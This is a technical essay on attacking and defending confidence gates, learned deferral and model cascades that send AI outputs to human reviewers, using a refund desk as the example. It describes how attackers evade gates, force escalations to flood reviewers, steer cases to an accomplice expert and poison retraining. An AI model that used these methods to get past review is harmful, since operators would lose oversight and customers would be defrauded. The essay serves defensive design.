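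In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl and colleagues (2018) tested seven published hate speech detectors by adding typos, removing or inserting spaces, and appending harmless words such as "love", which is a good-word attack. All the detectors were brittle, and a combination of the tricks also worked against Google's service. Character-based models held up better than word-based ones, and training on attacked examples helped only partly.

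Current language models handle misspellings far better than those detectors did, so the old typos are weak evidence about how a language model would moderate posts. But a language model also understands context, and a post can supply false context, as the comments in Li and colleagues' tests did.

A platform that removes high-scoring posts, sends mid-scoring ones to moderators and leaves the rest up has two cutoffs, as SpamBayes does. If posts stay visible while they wait for a moderator, an author gains by keeping a post's score just below the removal cutoff, even if a moderator deletes it the next day. If the platform hides posts during review, the author's opponents could try to get a post hidden by pushing it into the queue.

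### What carries over to language model gates

The good-word attack carries over most directly to language model pipelines. Shafran and colleagues' router prefixes work like a list of good words, since one short string moves the score of almost any query. Spammers who picked words from newspapers without testing them on the filter were using a kind of transfer attack, and they needed more words than spammers who could test.

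Test queries are easier to notice at a refund desk than at an email service because the desk handles far less traffic. A spammer can spread 4,300 test messages over millions of deliveries, but the same number of test queries would increase the desk's traffic by 43%, and the refused ones would go to clerks. This protection disappears if the attacker can test against a copy of the gate.

Missed spam is easier to detect than missed refund fraud. People who receive spam can see that the filter made a mistake, and Hotmail's volunteers supplied the labels needed to retrain its filter. Nobody complains when a refund desk pays a forged claim, so the desk would have to audit some paid claims before retraining.

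The SpamBayes attack becomes relevant where operators retrain on customers' queries. One percent of the support desk's 10,000 queries is 100 messages, which one person could send in an afternoon. But SpamBayes counts words, while a scorer such as DistilBERT learns in a more complicated way, so Nelson and colleagues' 36% is weak evidence of how much damage those 100 messages would do.

The stakes per case also differ. Dalvi and colleagues treated blocking a legitimate message as 10 to 1,000 times as bad as delivering spam, so their filter released anything doubtful. At the support desk, a wrong release does more harm than a deferral, so the desk should hold doubtful cases back. Holding them back makes evasion harder than it was for spammers, but it also makes escalation easier to force. In a cascade built to save money, each forced escalation costs little. A user who adds a prefix to get a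 better answer risks losing an account at most, while someone who splits deposits risks prison.

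## Does human review repair a fooled gate?

Human review can't correct wrong answers that get past the gate, because reviewers never see them. Suppose the support desk's 10,000 queries are one day's traffic, and its clerks correct all 1,200 wrong answers among the 3,000 deferred queries. Customers then get 210 wrong answers a day, all released by the gate. If attackers raise the confidence scores of 100 of the 1,200 so that the gate releases them, customers get 310, even though the clerks still make no mistakes.

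Better reviewers make evading review more valuable to an attacker. If reviewers catch half of the wrong answers they see, 100 wrong answers that evade review add 50 errors on average, because the reviewers would have missed the other 50 anyway. With perfect reviewers, the same 100 answers add 100 errors.

Evasion also hides the evidence an operator needs to improve the gate. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study platforms where an algorithm chooses which posts people review and then learns from their verdicts. The algorithm can't learn from a hostile post that avoids review, because it gets no verdict on that post. Random checks of released outputs would include some of these cases.

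### More cases than reviewers can handle

Forced escalation gives reviewers more cases than they can handle. Suppose they can handle 3,300 cases a day and 3,000 arrive. An attacker forces another 1,000 a day into the queue, all of them queries that the model had answered correctly. The reviewers have time for only 300 extra cases, so they fall 700 short every day.

The operator can let those cases wait, release the model's answers unreviewed, or refuse to answer. The figures below assume that the operator picks the 700 at random from the 4,000 in the queue and that the clerks make no mistakes.

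| Choice | Effect on the desk | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Let them wait | Backlog grows by 700 cases a day | Slow service for everyone in the queue |
| Release them | Wrong answers sent out double, from 210 to 420 a day | A 17.5% chance that a forged claim skips review |
| Refuse them | 525 other customers a day get no answer | Lost business for the operator |

The harm from waiting continues after the attack ends. After five days the backlog is 3,500 cases, more than a full day's work. If the attacker then stops, the clerks need almost 12 days to catch up, because they have spare time for only 300 cases a day.

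A refund desk can hold the money while a claim waits for review, but a platform often can't hold back a post. In Lykouris and Weng's model, the platform keeps or removes each post on arrival, and a reviewer may reverse the decision later. Each post also has a lifetime, after which nobody views it. If the review comes after that, it changes nothing, and leaving the post up while it waits has the same effect as approving it.

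Releasing the overflow unreviewed suits a fraudster best. About 30% of the 4,000 queued answers are wrong, so 700 random releases include about 210 wrong ones. A fraudster can overfill the queue and then submit forged claims, without fooling the gate. Each claim has a 17.5% chance of release, so the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 85%.

If the operator released the queued answers with the highest confidence scores instead of a random selection, other people's answers would go out unchecked. The forced cases would stay in the queue because the attacker has pushed their scores down.

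### Letting the queue decide

In the spring of 2023, Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts a month per reviewer. Lykouris and Weng say that platforms typically set two fixed thresholds on a post's estimated harm and send reviewers the posts that fall between them. These thresholds don't change with the length of the review queue.

Confidence gates also ignore how much a mistake would matter. Suppose half the posts of type A do 0.1 units of harm a day and the other half do 0.1 units of good. Of type B, 90% do 1 unit of good and 10% do 4 units of harm. An algorithm that can't tell posts of the same type apart has 50% confidence on a type A post and 90% on a type B post, so a confidence gate sends A to reviewers and releases B. But keeping every post would allow an average of 0.05 units of harm per type A post per day and 0.4 per type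 B post, so reviewing a type B post prevents eight times as much harm.

Lykouris and Weng's rule compares that saving with the queue. It sends a post to reviewers if

β · r · ℓ ≥ Q,

where r is the expected daily loss without review, ℓ is the post's lifetime in days, Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, and β is a weight that the operator sets. With β = 10 and a lifetime of 30 days, a type A post gets a review only if at most 15 of its type are waiting, and a type B post only if at most 120 are.

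The rule therefore caps the length of the queue whatever arrives. Lykouris and Weng prove that the rule's average loss, relative to a benchmark with the same arrivals and staff, grows with the square root of the longest lifetime. The loss grows in proportion to that lifetime if a platform relies only on the algorithm or only on people.

The model does not include an attacker, and posts that the rule does not admit to the review queue keep the algorithm's decision. An attacker could fill the queue's 120 places with type B posts, and a harmful type B post that arrived later would stay up without review. The guarantee could still hold during such a flood, because the benchmark is subject to it too. The model also assumes that reviewers always judge correctly.

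Banks have a similar limit on how many suspicious applications their analysts can read. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), developed at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tests this situation with a public set of one million artificial bank account applications and 50 simulated fraud analysts, each of whom can handle a limited number of cases per batch. A high score means likely fraud. In the simplest system, the computer declines the top-scoring 5% of each batch, sends the next-highest-scoring applications to analysts until they reach their limit, and accepts the rest.

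Ranking applications could let an attacker crowd others out of human review. With 250 applications in a batch and room for 50 reviews, the computer declines about 12 and accepts about 188 without review. An attacker who could submit 50 applications that scored just below the top 12 would fill every review place, and the computer would accept every application ranked below them, fraudulent or not. Alves and colleagues didn't test attacks, so this is an inference from the design.

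They did measure how much review helps in ordinary conditions. Their loss counts each accepted fraud as 1 and each honest applicant declined as about one nineteenth. The loss was 918 for the model alone and between 746 and 768 with a mixed team of analysts, about 17% lower. Letting analysts review up to half of each batch instead of a fifth made almost no difference. A bank short of analysts could therefore review only the highest-scoring cases with little increase in loss, as long as nobody is manipulating the scores.

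### Do reviewers correct the model?

Reviewers who see a wrong answer don't always correct it. Researchers call the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion automation bias. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment that found one of the largest effects, in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. On those 12, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time, down from 79.7%. Even very experienced readers dropped to 45.5%, from 82.3%.

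If the desk's clerks did as badly as the very experienced radiologists, 654 of the 1,200 wrong answers in the queue would go out anyway, compared with about 210 at the radiologists' better rate. Removing the AI label probably wouldn't help. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which the same paper describes, people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whether or not it had the AI label.

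Other studies found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% cutoff 67 times. Of those changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38, about 7% of all assessments, replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. At the same rates, 3,000 reviews a day would fix about 155 mistakes and create about 204.

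People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with the general public. One group followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%, and both rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

The type of reviewer may explain much of the difference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. Three used experts doing their real work and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four that found no bias also used experts on familiar tasks. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists are a clear exception to this pattern.

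A support clerk falls somewhere between the two, with a familiar task but a daily target. The effort needed to correct an answer also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels and corrected fewer wrong ones when correcting took extra work. At a support desk, approving the model's answer may take one click, while correcting it means writing a new one.

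The evidence on time pressure is mixed, and it comes from short experiments with no growing queue. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change the rate of automation bias, which was about 7%, but it made the resulting errors larger. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a related effect in pathology, where AI advice that matched an expert's own wrong estimate reinforced that estimate. Time pressure weakened this effect.

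Reviewers can also be accurate overall and still add little. Alves and colleagues simulated one group of analysts whose decisions depended heavily on the model's score. These analysts were about as accurate as the others, but the loss was about 815 with them and about 740 with standard analysts. They tended to make mistakes on the same applications as the model, so they caught fewer of its mistakes. Alves and colleagues programmed this behaviour, so the result shows how deference would affect the loss, not how common deference is.

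A gate can reduce deference by hiding the answer it held back. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) tested this with clinicians making treatment decisions. The clinicians were right 62% of the time alone, 50% with inaccurate AI advice, and 55% when the AI abstained instead, with margins of error of about 15 points either way. Abstention didn't restore their unaided judgement and increased false negatives, perhaps because some of them took the AI's abstention as reassurance.

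A reviewer who can't see the model's answer can still be misled by the attacker's text. For example, a clerk who checks the refund deadline in the same poisoned forum post as the model may reach the same wrong conclusion.

### Learned deferral

A confidence gate asks only whether the model is likely to be right. Learned deferral also takes into account whether the person is. It uses a classifier h, which answers, and a rejector r, which assigns each case to the classifier (r = 0) or to the expert (r = 1). Mozannar and Sontag define the system's error rate as

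L(h, r) = E[1{h(x) ≠ y}·1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y}·1{r(x) = 1}],

where y is the correct answer and m is the expert's. They prove that the best rejector defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right on that case as the classifier.

If the model is 70% likely to be right about a technical question that clerks get right 60% of the time, learned deferral keeps the question with the model. If the model is 90% likely to be right about a billing question that clerks get right 97% of the time, learned deferral sends the question to a clerk. A confidence gate with a threshold of 0.8 would send the technical question to a clerk and keep the billing question with the model.

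Mozannar and Sontag show that deferral can fail when an operator trains the model first, estimates the experts' accuracy separately and then compares the two. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the model can only separate labels with a straight line. A model that fits one line to both groups does badly on both. If the model and the rejector learn together, the model can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

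Their rule doesn't limit how many cases an expert receives. *Cost Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, also from Feedzai, adds such limits and assigns cases to minimize the expected cost of errors. Estimating each expert's strengths is hard, though. In Alves and colleagues' tests with the mixed team, two methods that predicted each analyst's mistakes did worse than assigning cases at random. The methods may have had too few examples of fraud to learn from.

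The rejector also learns each expert's accuracy from past cases, which may look nothing like an attacker's. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* reports that changes in the data impair learned deferral even without an attacker.

### Sending cases to the wrong expert

An attacker can also target the rejector directly. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, by Montreuil and colleagues (2025), studies systems in which the model and the experts are fixed and only the rejector is trainable. The attacker makes a small change to the input that alters which of them gets the case but not the answers they would give.

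One version of the attack sends each case to any agent that is likely to get it wrong. The other steers cases to an agent the attacker chooses. That agent could be the least accurate expert, or an accomplice who earns a fee for each case, such as a specialist doctor or an outside service provider.

Montreuil and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The model was right on 61.0% of images. They simulated three experts, who knew 58, 47 and 5 of the categories. Each expert was 94% accurate on the categories they knew and guessed on the rest. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness scale. The third column shows SARD, the paper's defence.

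| Attack | Accuracy, ordinary rejector | Accuracy, SARD | Target's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 67.0% | |
| Toward any wrong agent | 17.2% | 49.8% | |
| Toward the model | 61.1% | 64.8% | 61.0% |
| Toward expert 1 | 54.4% | 62.4% | 53.9% |
| Toward expert 2 | 45.4% | 62.1% | 45.1% |
| Toward expert 3 | 13.4% | 64.8% | 5.8% |

With the ordinary rejector, accuracy under three of the steering attacks almost equals the targeted expert's own accuracy, so nearly every image must have gone to that expert. Steering images to Expert 3 was harder, since accuracy under that attack was 13.4%, more than twice what the expert achieves alone.

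SARD trains the rejector to keep its choices stable. The rejector scores each agent and picks the one with the highest score. SARD's training objective penalizes the largest change in the gaps between scores that a small change to the input can cause.

Its guarantee concerns the worst-case loss, meaning the loss when an attacker makes the most damaging change within a fixed size limit. If the model's loss is within ε₀ of the best possible and training brings the rejector within ε₁ of the best value of its objective, the system's worst-case loss is within about ε₀ + 0.69ε₁ of the best achievable. The theorem assumes that the families of possible models and rejectors are rich enough for this to hold. The guarantee doesn't establish how low the best achievable loss is, and it doesn't certify any particular decision.

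The SARD defence improves average accuracy only if attacks are common. On unaltered images, the ordinary rejector was 11.8 points more accurate than the model alone, and SARD's gain was about half as large. If a share p of images carries the attack toward any wrong agent, accuracy is (72.8 − 55.6p)% for the ordinary rejector and (67.0 − 17.2p)% for SARD. The ordinary rejector is more accurate on average until about 15% of images are attacked. Above about 35%, both do worse than the model with no experts, assuming the attacker doesn't target the model instead.

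If 200 hostile queries were added to 10,000 ordinary ones, the ordinary rejector would average about 72% accuracy and SARD about 67%. An operator might still choose SARD if errors on hostile queries did more harm, since its accuracy on those queries would be 49.8%, compared with 17.2% for the ordinary rejector.

The defence reduced performance on ordinary data much less in the other tests. In predicting California house prices, it added no measurable error on ordinary data and kept the average error at 0.17 to 0.18 under attack, while the undefended system's error rose from 0.17 to as much as 0.41. In finding objects in photographs, it lowered the score from 44.4 to 43.9 on ordinary data but kept it at 39.0 or higher under attack, while the undefended system's score fell to 9.7.

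SARD's training and the tests used the same search method to find damaging changes, so a different attack might do better against it. The tests used images and tables of numbers, which an attacker can alter by tiny amounts. A rejector that reads text would face attacks closer to Shafran and colleagues' router prefixes, which steer almost any query to the strong model.

An accomplice among the experts would be harder to notice than a weak expert. If the accomplice is as accurate as the other experts, the attack leaves the system's accuracy unchanged, and the only traces are that the accomplice handles more cases and bills more. A daily limit on each expert's cases, like the limits in Feedzai's work, would cap what the accomplice could earn.

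## What makes a gate harder to exploit, and at what cost?

Input filters, RerouteGuard, RobustRAG and trained rejection are all meant to stop an attacker from manipulating the score. An operator can also assume that some attacks will succeed and limit how much the attacker gains from each one.

### What official guidance asks of deployers

Forced escalation resembles energy-latency attacks, which disrupt a service and require only the ability to send queries. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide to attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers these attacks. It suggests that deployers log and monitor usage, ban malicious users, cap the number of queries and return less information, for example by withholding token probabilities. It warns that such limits can also hinder legitimate use.

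The guide also suggests designing systems on the assumption that a model will produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it. It recommends that anyone who proposes a defence try to break it, and measure accuracy and robustness together.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) lists the ten main risks for language model applications. One entry, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, describes "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up the bill of an operator who pays per use. The entry recommends limiting input size and queued actions, setting quotas for each user, watching for unusual consumption and keeping part of the service running under heavy load. It gives no figures for how well these measures work.

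Unbounded consumption rose four places in the 2026 edition, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). Practitioners' votes drove the rise, so it reflects growing concern rather than a count of attacks. The project leads advise building systems so that "when the model is fooled, and it will be, nothing important breaks."

### Random checks of released outputs

Gate evasion works because reviewers never see the released answers. If the operator sends reviewers a random 2% of those answers, regardless of confidence score, an attacker can't avoid the check by raising the score.

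Suppose 200 hostile queries reach the support desk on top of its usual 10,000, and the gate releases a wrong answer to each. The desk then releases 7,200 answers and checks a random 2% of them, or 144, which adds about 5% to the clerks' daily queue of 3,000. The sample should include about four of the 200 wrong answers and has a 98% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) of including at least one.

That figure assumes the clerk recognises the wrong answer. The last column below uses the 45.5% accuracy of the very experienced radiologists who saw a wrong AI suggestion.

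| Bad answers released | Expected in the sample | Chance of catching at least one, perfect clerks | Same, clerks who recognise 45.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 18% | 9% |
| 50 | 1 | 64% | 37% |
| 200 | 4 | 98% | 84% |

A fraudster with one large forged claim therefore has a 98% chance of escaping the check. The desk would have to check 98% of its output to catch a single bad answer 98% of the time. The check may also come too late unless the desk holds the payment until a clerk has finished.

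Catching one bad answer doesn't show that an attack is under way, because the gate releases 210 wrong answers on an ordinary day and about four of them end up in the sample. The hostile queries would raise this to about eight. An alarm set at nine or more errors would go off on about 3% of ordinary days and only 44% of days with an attack. Over a week of attacks, the sample would contain about 57 errors instead of 29, which is hard to explain by chance. A clerk may notice the attack sooner if the errors have something in common, such as an odd suffix or the same forum post.

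### Budgets and alarms

Ordinary rate limits count requests, but an attacker who forces escalation makes each request more expensive to serve without sending more requests or longer ones. The operator therefore needs to limit escalations as well.

This example uses the cascade in which the weak model costs 1 unit, the strong one costs 25, and the operator charges 10 units per query. A user who sends 20 queries a day normally triggers about six escalations. The table shows what the operator earns from a user who forces as many escalations as the limit allows, and how often an honest user would reach the limit.

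| Escalations allowed per 20 queries | Operator's result from an attacker | Honest users who would exceed the limit on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | +5 | 23% |
| 9 | −45 | 5% |
| 11 | −95 | 0.5% |
| No limit | −320 | None |

A limit strict enough to prevent any loss would inconvenience almost a quarter of honest users every day. A limit of 11 hardly affects honest users and cuts the loss by 70%. These figures assume that everyone's questions are equally hard, so people with harder questions would reach the limit more often.

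The operator must also decide what happens once the limit is reached. A cascade built to save money can return the weak model's answer, which fits OWASP's advice to keep part of the service running. At a refund desk, that would let through the claims the gate was meant to hold back, so those claims should wait for a clerk.

Sun and colleagues recommend monitoring cascades for abnormal escalation patterns, avoiding overly lightweight or uncalibrated decision modules, and testing cascades under attack as well as on clean data. Large-scale forced escalation is easy to see. If 30% of 10,000 daily queries normally go to clerks, chance alone moves the total by about 46 in either direction, so an attack that adds 1,000 stands out. Evasion is harder to spot this way because 100 evasions lower the total by only 100, which ordinary changes in the mix of queries could hide.

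A better way to detect forced escalation is to track how often the deferred answers are right. At the support desk, clerks normally find that 60% of them are. If an attacker forces 1,000 correct answers into the queue, this rises to 70%, which the clerks learn from work they already do. In a cascade, the operator can compare the weak and strong models' answers to each escalated query and watch for a rise in agreement. This wouldn't work if the attack also spoiled the weak model's answer, as Sun and colleagues' suffixes did.

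Per-user limits miss attackers who don't send the queries themselves. If a middleman adds a prefix to other people's queries, or someone plants a document, the resulting escalations would use up honest users' budgets. To catch this, the operator would have to monitor escalations by document and topic as well as by account. An attacker can also get around the limits by spreading queries over many accounts.

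### A second model as verifier

An operator can have a second model answer the query and release the first model's answer only if the two agree. This helps to the extent that the models make different mistakes, but models from different developers share more mistakes than one might expect.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. More accurate models are therefore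 better verifiers in one respect, but their errors are less independent. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, found even more overlap, with the models that got a question wrong picking the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

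The verifier at the support desk is less useful when it makes the same errors as the first model. The table shows how many of the 210 wrong answers that the gate normally releases would still get through, assuming that every query has four possible answers and that the verifier, like the first model, is wrong 14.1% of the time overall.

| Assumption | Verifier also wrong on these queries | Picks the same wrong answer | Wrong answers still released |
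|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 14.1% | 33% | 10 |
| Same queries are hard for both | 50% | 33% | 35 |
| Overlap as in Kim and colleagues' 71 models | 50% | 60% | 63 |
| Overlap as in the Colombian law test | 50% | 87% | 91 |

The 50% is only an illustration, but it shows that a verifier could miss six to nine times as many errors as it would if its mistakes were independent of the first model's. A verifier also adds reviews. With independent mistakes, it would wrongly dispute about 960 of the 6,790 right answers and lengthen the queue by almost a third.

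Adding more models and taking a majority vote doesn't solve this. In the Colombian test, a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so a gate that released an answer only when all 15 agreed would release wrong answers on at most 1.6%. But it would have to defer at least about 8% of questions, and probably far more, because the other 14 models make more mistakes than the best one. An attacker could also force a review by fooling just one of the 15.

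High confidence from two companies' models doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The 2026 paper *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found that GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answers to some questions, with average confidence scores of about 0.85 and 0.78 respectively. But there were only 12 such questions, the overlap wasn't statistically significant, and some of them may have had faulty answer keys.

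Most of this evidence concerns ordinary mistakes, but attackers can do more damage by searching for input that fools both models. The suffixes that Sun and colleagues built for one decision module still worked on a closely related one, and prefixes used to attack routers succeeded even when four routers voted. Vassilev and colleagues warn that models which screen another model's output are also open to attack and may fail on the same inputs as the model they screen.

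*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a verifier finds more errors with a fresh context or different weights. Models looked for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably written. Giving the same model a fresh session, without the conversation that produced the work, raised its F1 score only from 27.1% to 28.6%, which could be chance. One such review plus one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by the original model. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's skill rather than its independence. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model, reviewed no better than the original model, which suggests that an inexpensive verifier may add little.

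Song's study is small and includes no attacker, and even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors. Still, it suggests using two different models when the operator is already paying for two reviews.

A verifier in a fresh session still reads the attacker's text, and possibly the same planted documents. A refund desk can get more independent evidence by checking a customer's claim against its own order and delivery records, which the customer can't edit. This check doesn't depend on a model's confidence, but it works only for facts the operator has on file.

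### Random and hidden thresholds

An attacker can search for a fixed threshold and then aim just above it. An operator could instead draw a new threshold for each query, say between 0.75 and 0.85 rather than always 0.8. The attacker would then need a score of 0.85 to be sure of release.

The random threshold adds little to the total penalty on ordinary traffic. Suppose that scores equal the true chance of being right and that 500 of the day's answers have scores spread evenly across this band. Under the penalties used for Chow's rule, the random threshold would add about 2 units a day to the desk's total of 810.

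The protection is also small. An attacker who can push a wrong answer's confidence above 0.95, as some false comments did in Li and colleagues' tests, gets past either gate. A weaker attacker may gain from the randomness by retrying. A wrong answer that scores 0.76 never passes a fixed threshold of 0.8, but it passes the random one 10% of the time, so 20 tries would give it an 88% chance of passing at least once. The operator can prevent this by drawing one threshold for each order number and reusing it if the claim comes back.

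Lee and colleagues' learning gate also drew its thresholds at random, but it kept adapting them, so its success against a hostile AI agent doesn't show how much the randomness helped.

Hiding the threshold and the score makes searching slower. Both NIST's guide and OWASP's entry suggest withholding token probabilities, which an attacker could use to see how close each attempt came. But the operator can't easily hide the result, because customers see whether the desk has paid them and how long an answer took. Making every answer as slow as the strong model's would hide the timing difference, but the cascade would lose its speed advantage. The operator also shouldn't write the threshold into the model's instructions, where it could leak. According to Help Net Security, the 2026 OWASP list broadened its entry on leaked system prompts to cover hidden context in general.

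Secrecy also does little against transfer attacks, such as Shafran and colleagues' prefixes for commercial routers, which don't need the threshold.

### Escalation by stakes

An operator can choose which cases to review by how much a mistake would cost. If the refund desk sends every claim above $100 to a clerk, a forged $5,000 claim can't be paid automatically, however high its confidence score.

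The dollar limit has to be independent of the score. Releasing a claim whenever its expected loss is below the cost of a review would be more economical, but the limit would then rise with the score. If a review costs $5, a claim scored at 0.95 would go through up to $100, and one scored at 0.999 up to $5,000. An attacker who raised a claim's score from 0.95 to 0.999 could steal 50 times as much with it.

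With a fixed limit of $100, the fraudster can split the $5,000 into 50 claims, but this raises the chance that a random 2% check includes at least one of them from 2% to 64%. If 5% of the 7,000 answers released each day involved more than $100, the limit would add 350 reviews a day, about 12% more work for the clerks.

Vassilev and colleagues describe related designs that give several models different permissions, or let a model reach untrusted material only through a narrow, well-defined interface. These restrictions also limit the damage a fooled model can do, however confident it is.

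Escalation by stakes does nothing about low-value fraud, and it gives attackers another way to force escalation, since anyone who files a large claim reaches a clerk without manipulating a score. The desk should therefore take the amount from its order records rather than the customer's message, so that only someone with a large order can trigger the rule. A cascade that sends all medical questions to the strong model has a similar weakness, because users can reach that model by adding a medical detail to any question. Where stakes aren't a sum of money, a model may have to judge them from the text, and attackers can manipulate that judgement too.

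### Limits on repeated tries

If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, a fraudster limited to three tries has a 3% chance of getting through, compared with 95% over 300 tries.

Attackers can open more accounts, so a limit on tries per account works by making attacks unprofitable. Suppose a successful claim is worth $100, 1% of tries succeed, and a new account costs the attacker $2. Three tries per account earn $3 on average, so the attack is still profitable. One try earns only $1, so the attacker loses money. The operator could raise the price of an account by verifying identity, which NIST's guide mentions as a way to make monitoring more effective.

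Tying the limit to the order is better than tying it to the account. Once the gate defers a claim, the desk can send every later claim for the same order to a clerk, whatever its score. The attacker then gets only one chance per order, and each order takes up at most one place in the queue. But an honest customer who made a mistake the first time also has to wait for a clerk, and an attacker who knew other customers' order numbers could trigger deferrals to slow down their refunds.

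Limiting the number of attempts doesn't stop an attacker who practises in private on a copy of the models, or a good substitute, and submits only the attempt that worked.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Against gate evasion | Against forced escalation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random check of 2% of released outputs | Detects repeated attacks; catches a single case only 2% of the time | None | About 5% more reviews at the support desk |
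| Escalation budgets and alarms | Little, unless evasion is common enough to lower the escalation rate | Caps each account's gains; misses attacks spread over many accounts or sent through honest users | Honest users with hard questions reach the limit |
| Separate verifier | Useful if the models don't share the mistake or fall for the same attack | Makes it easier, because fooling either model causes a review | A second model call, plus reviews when the models disagree |
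| Random or hidden thresholds | Slows the search for the threshold; fails against very high scores | Little | Small on ordinary traffic; hiding response times makes every answer slow |
| Escalation by stakes | Caps the loss from each fooled decision; leaves small cases exposed | Can make it easier, unless the stakes come from trusted records | About 12% more reviews in the example |
| Limits on repeated tries | Strong against trial and error; none against private practice | Limits how many cases one account or order can add to the queue | Honest customers who make a mistake have to wait |
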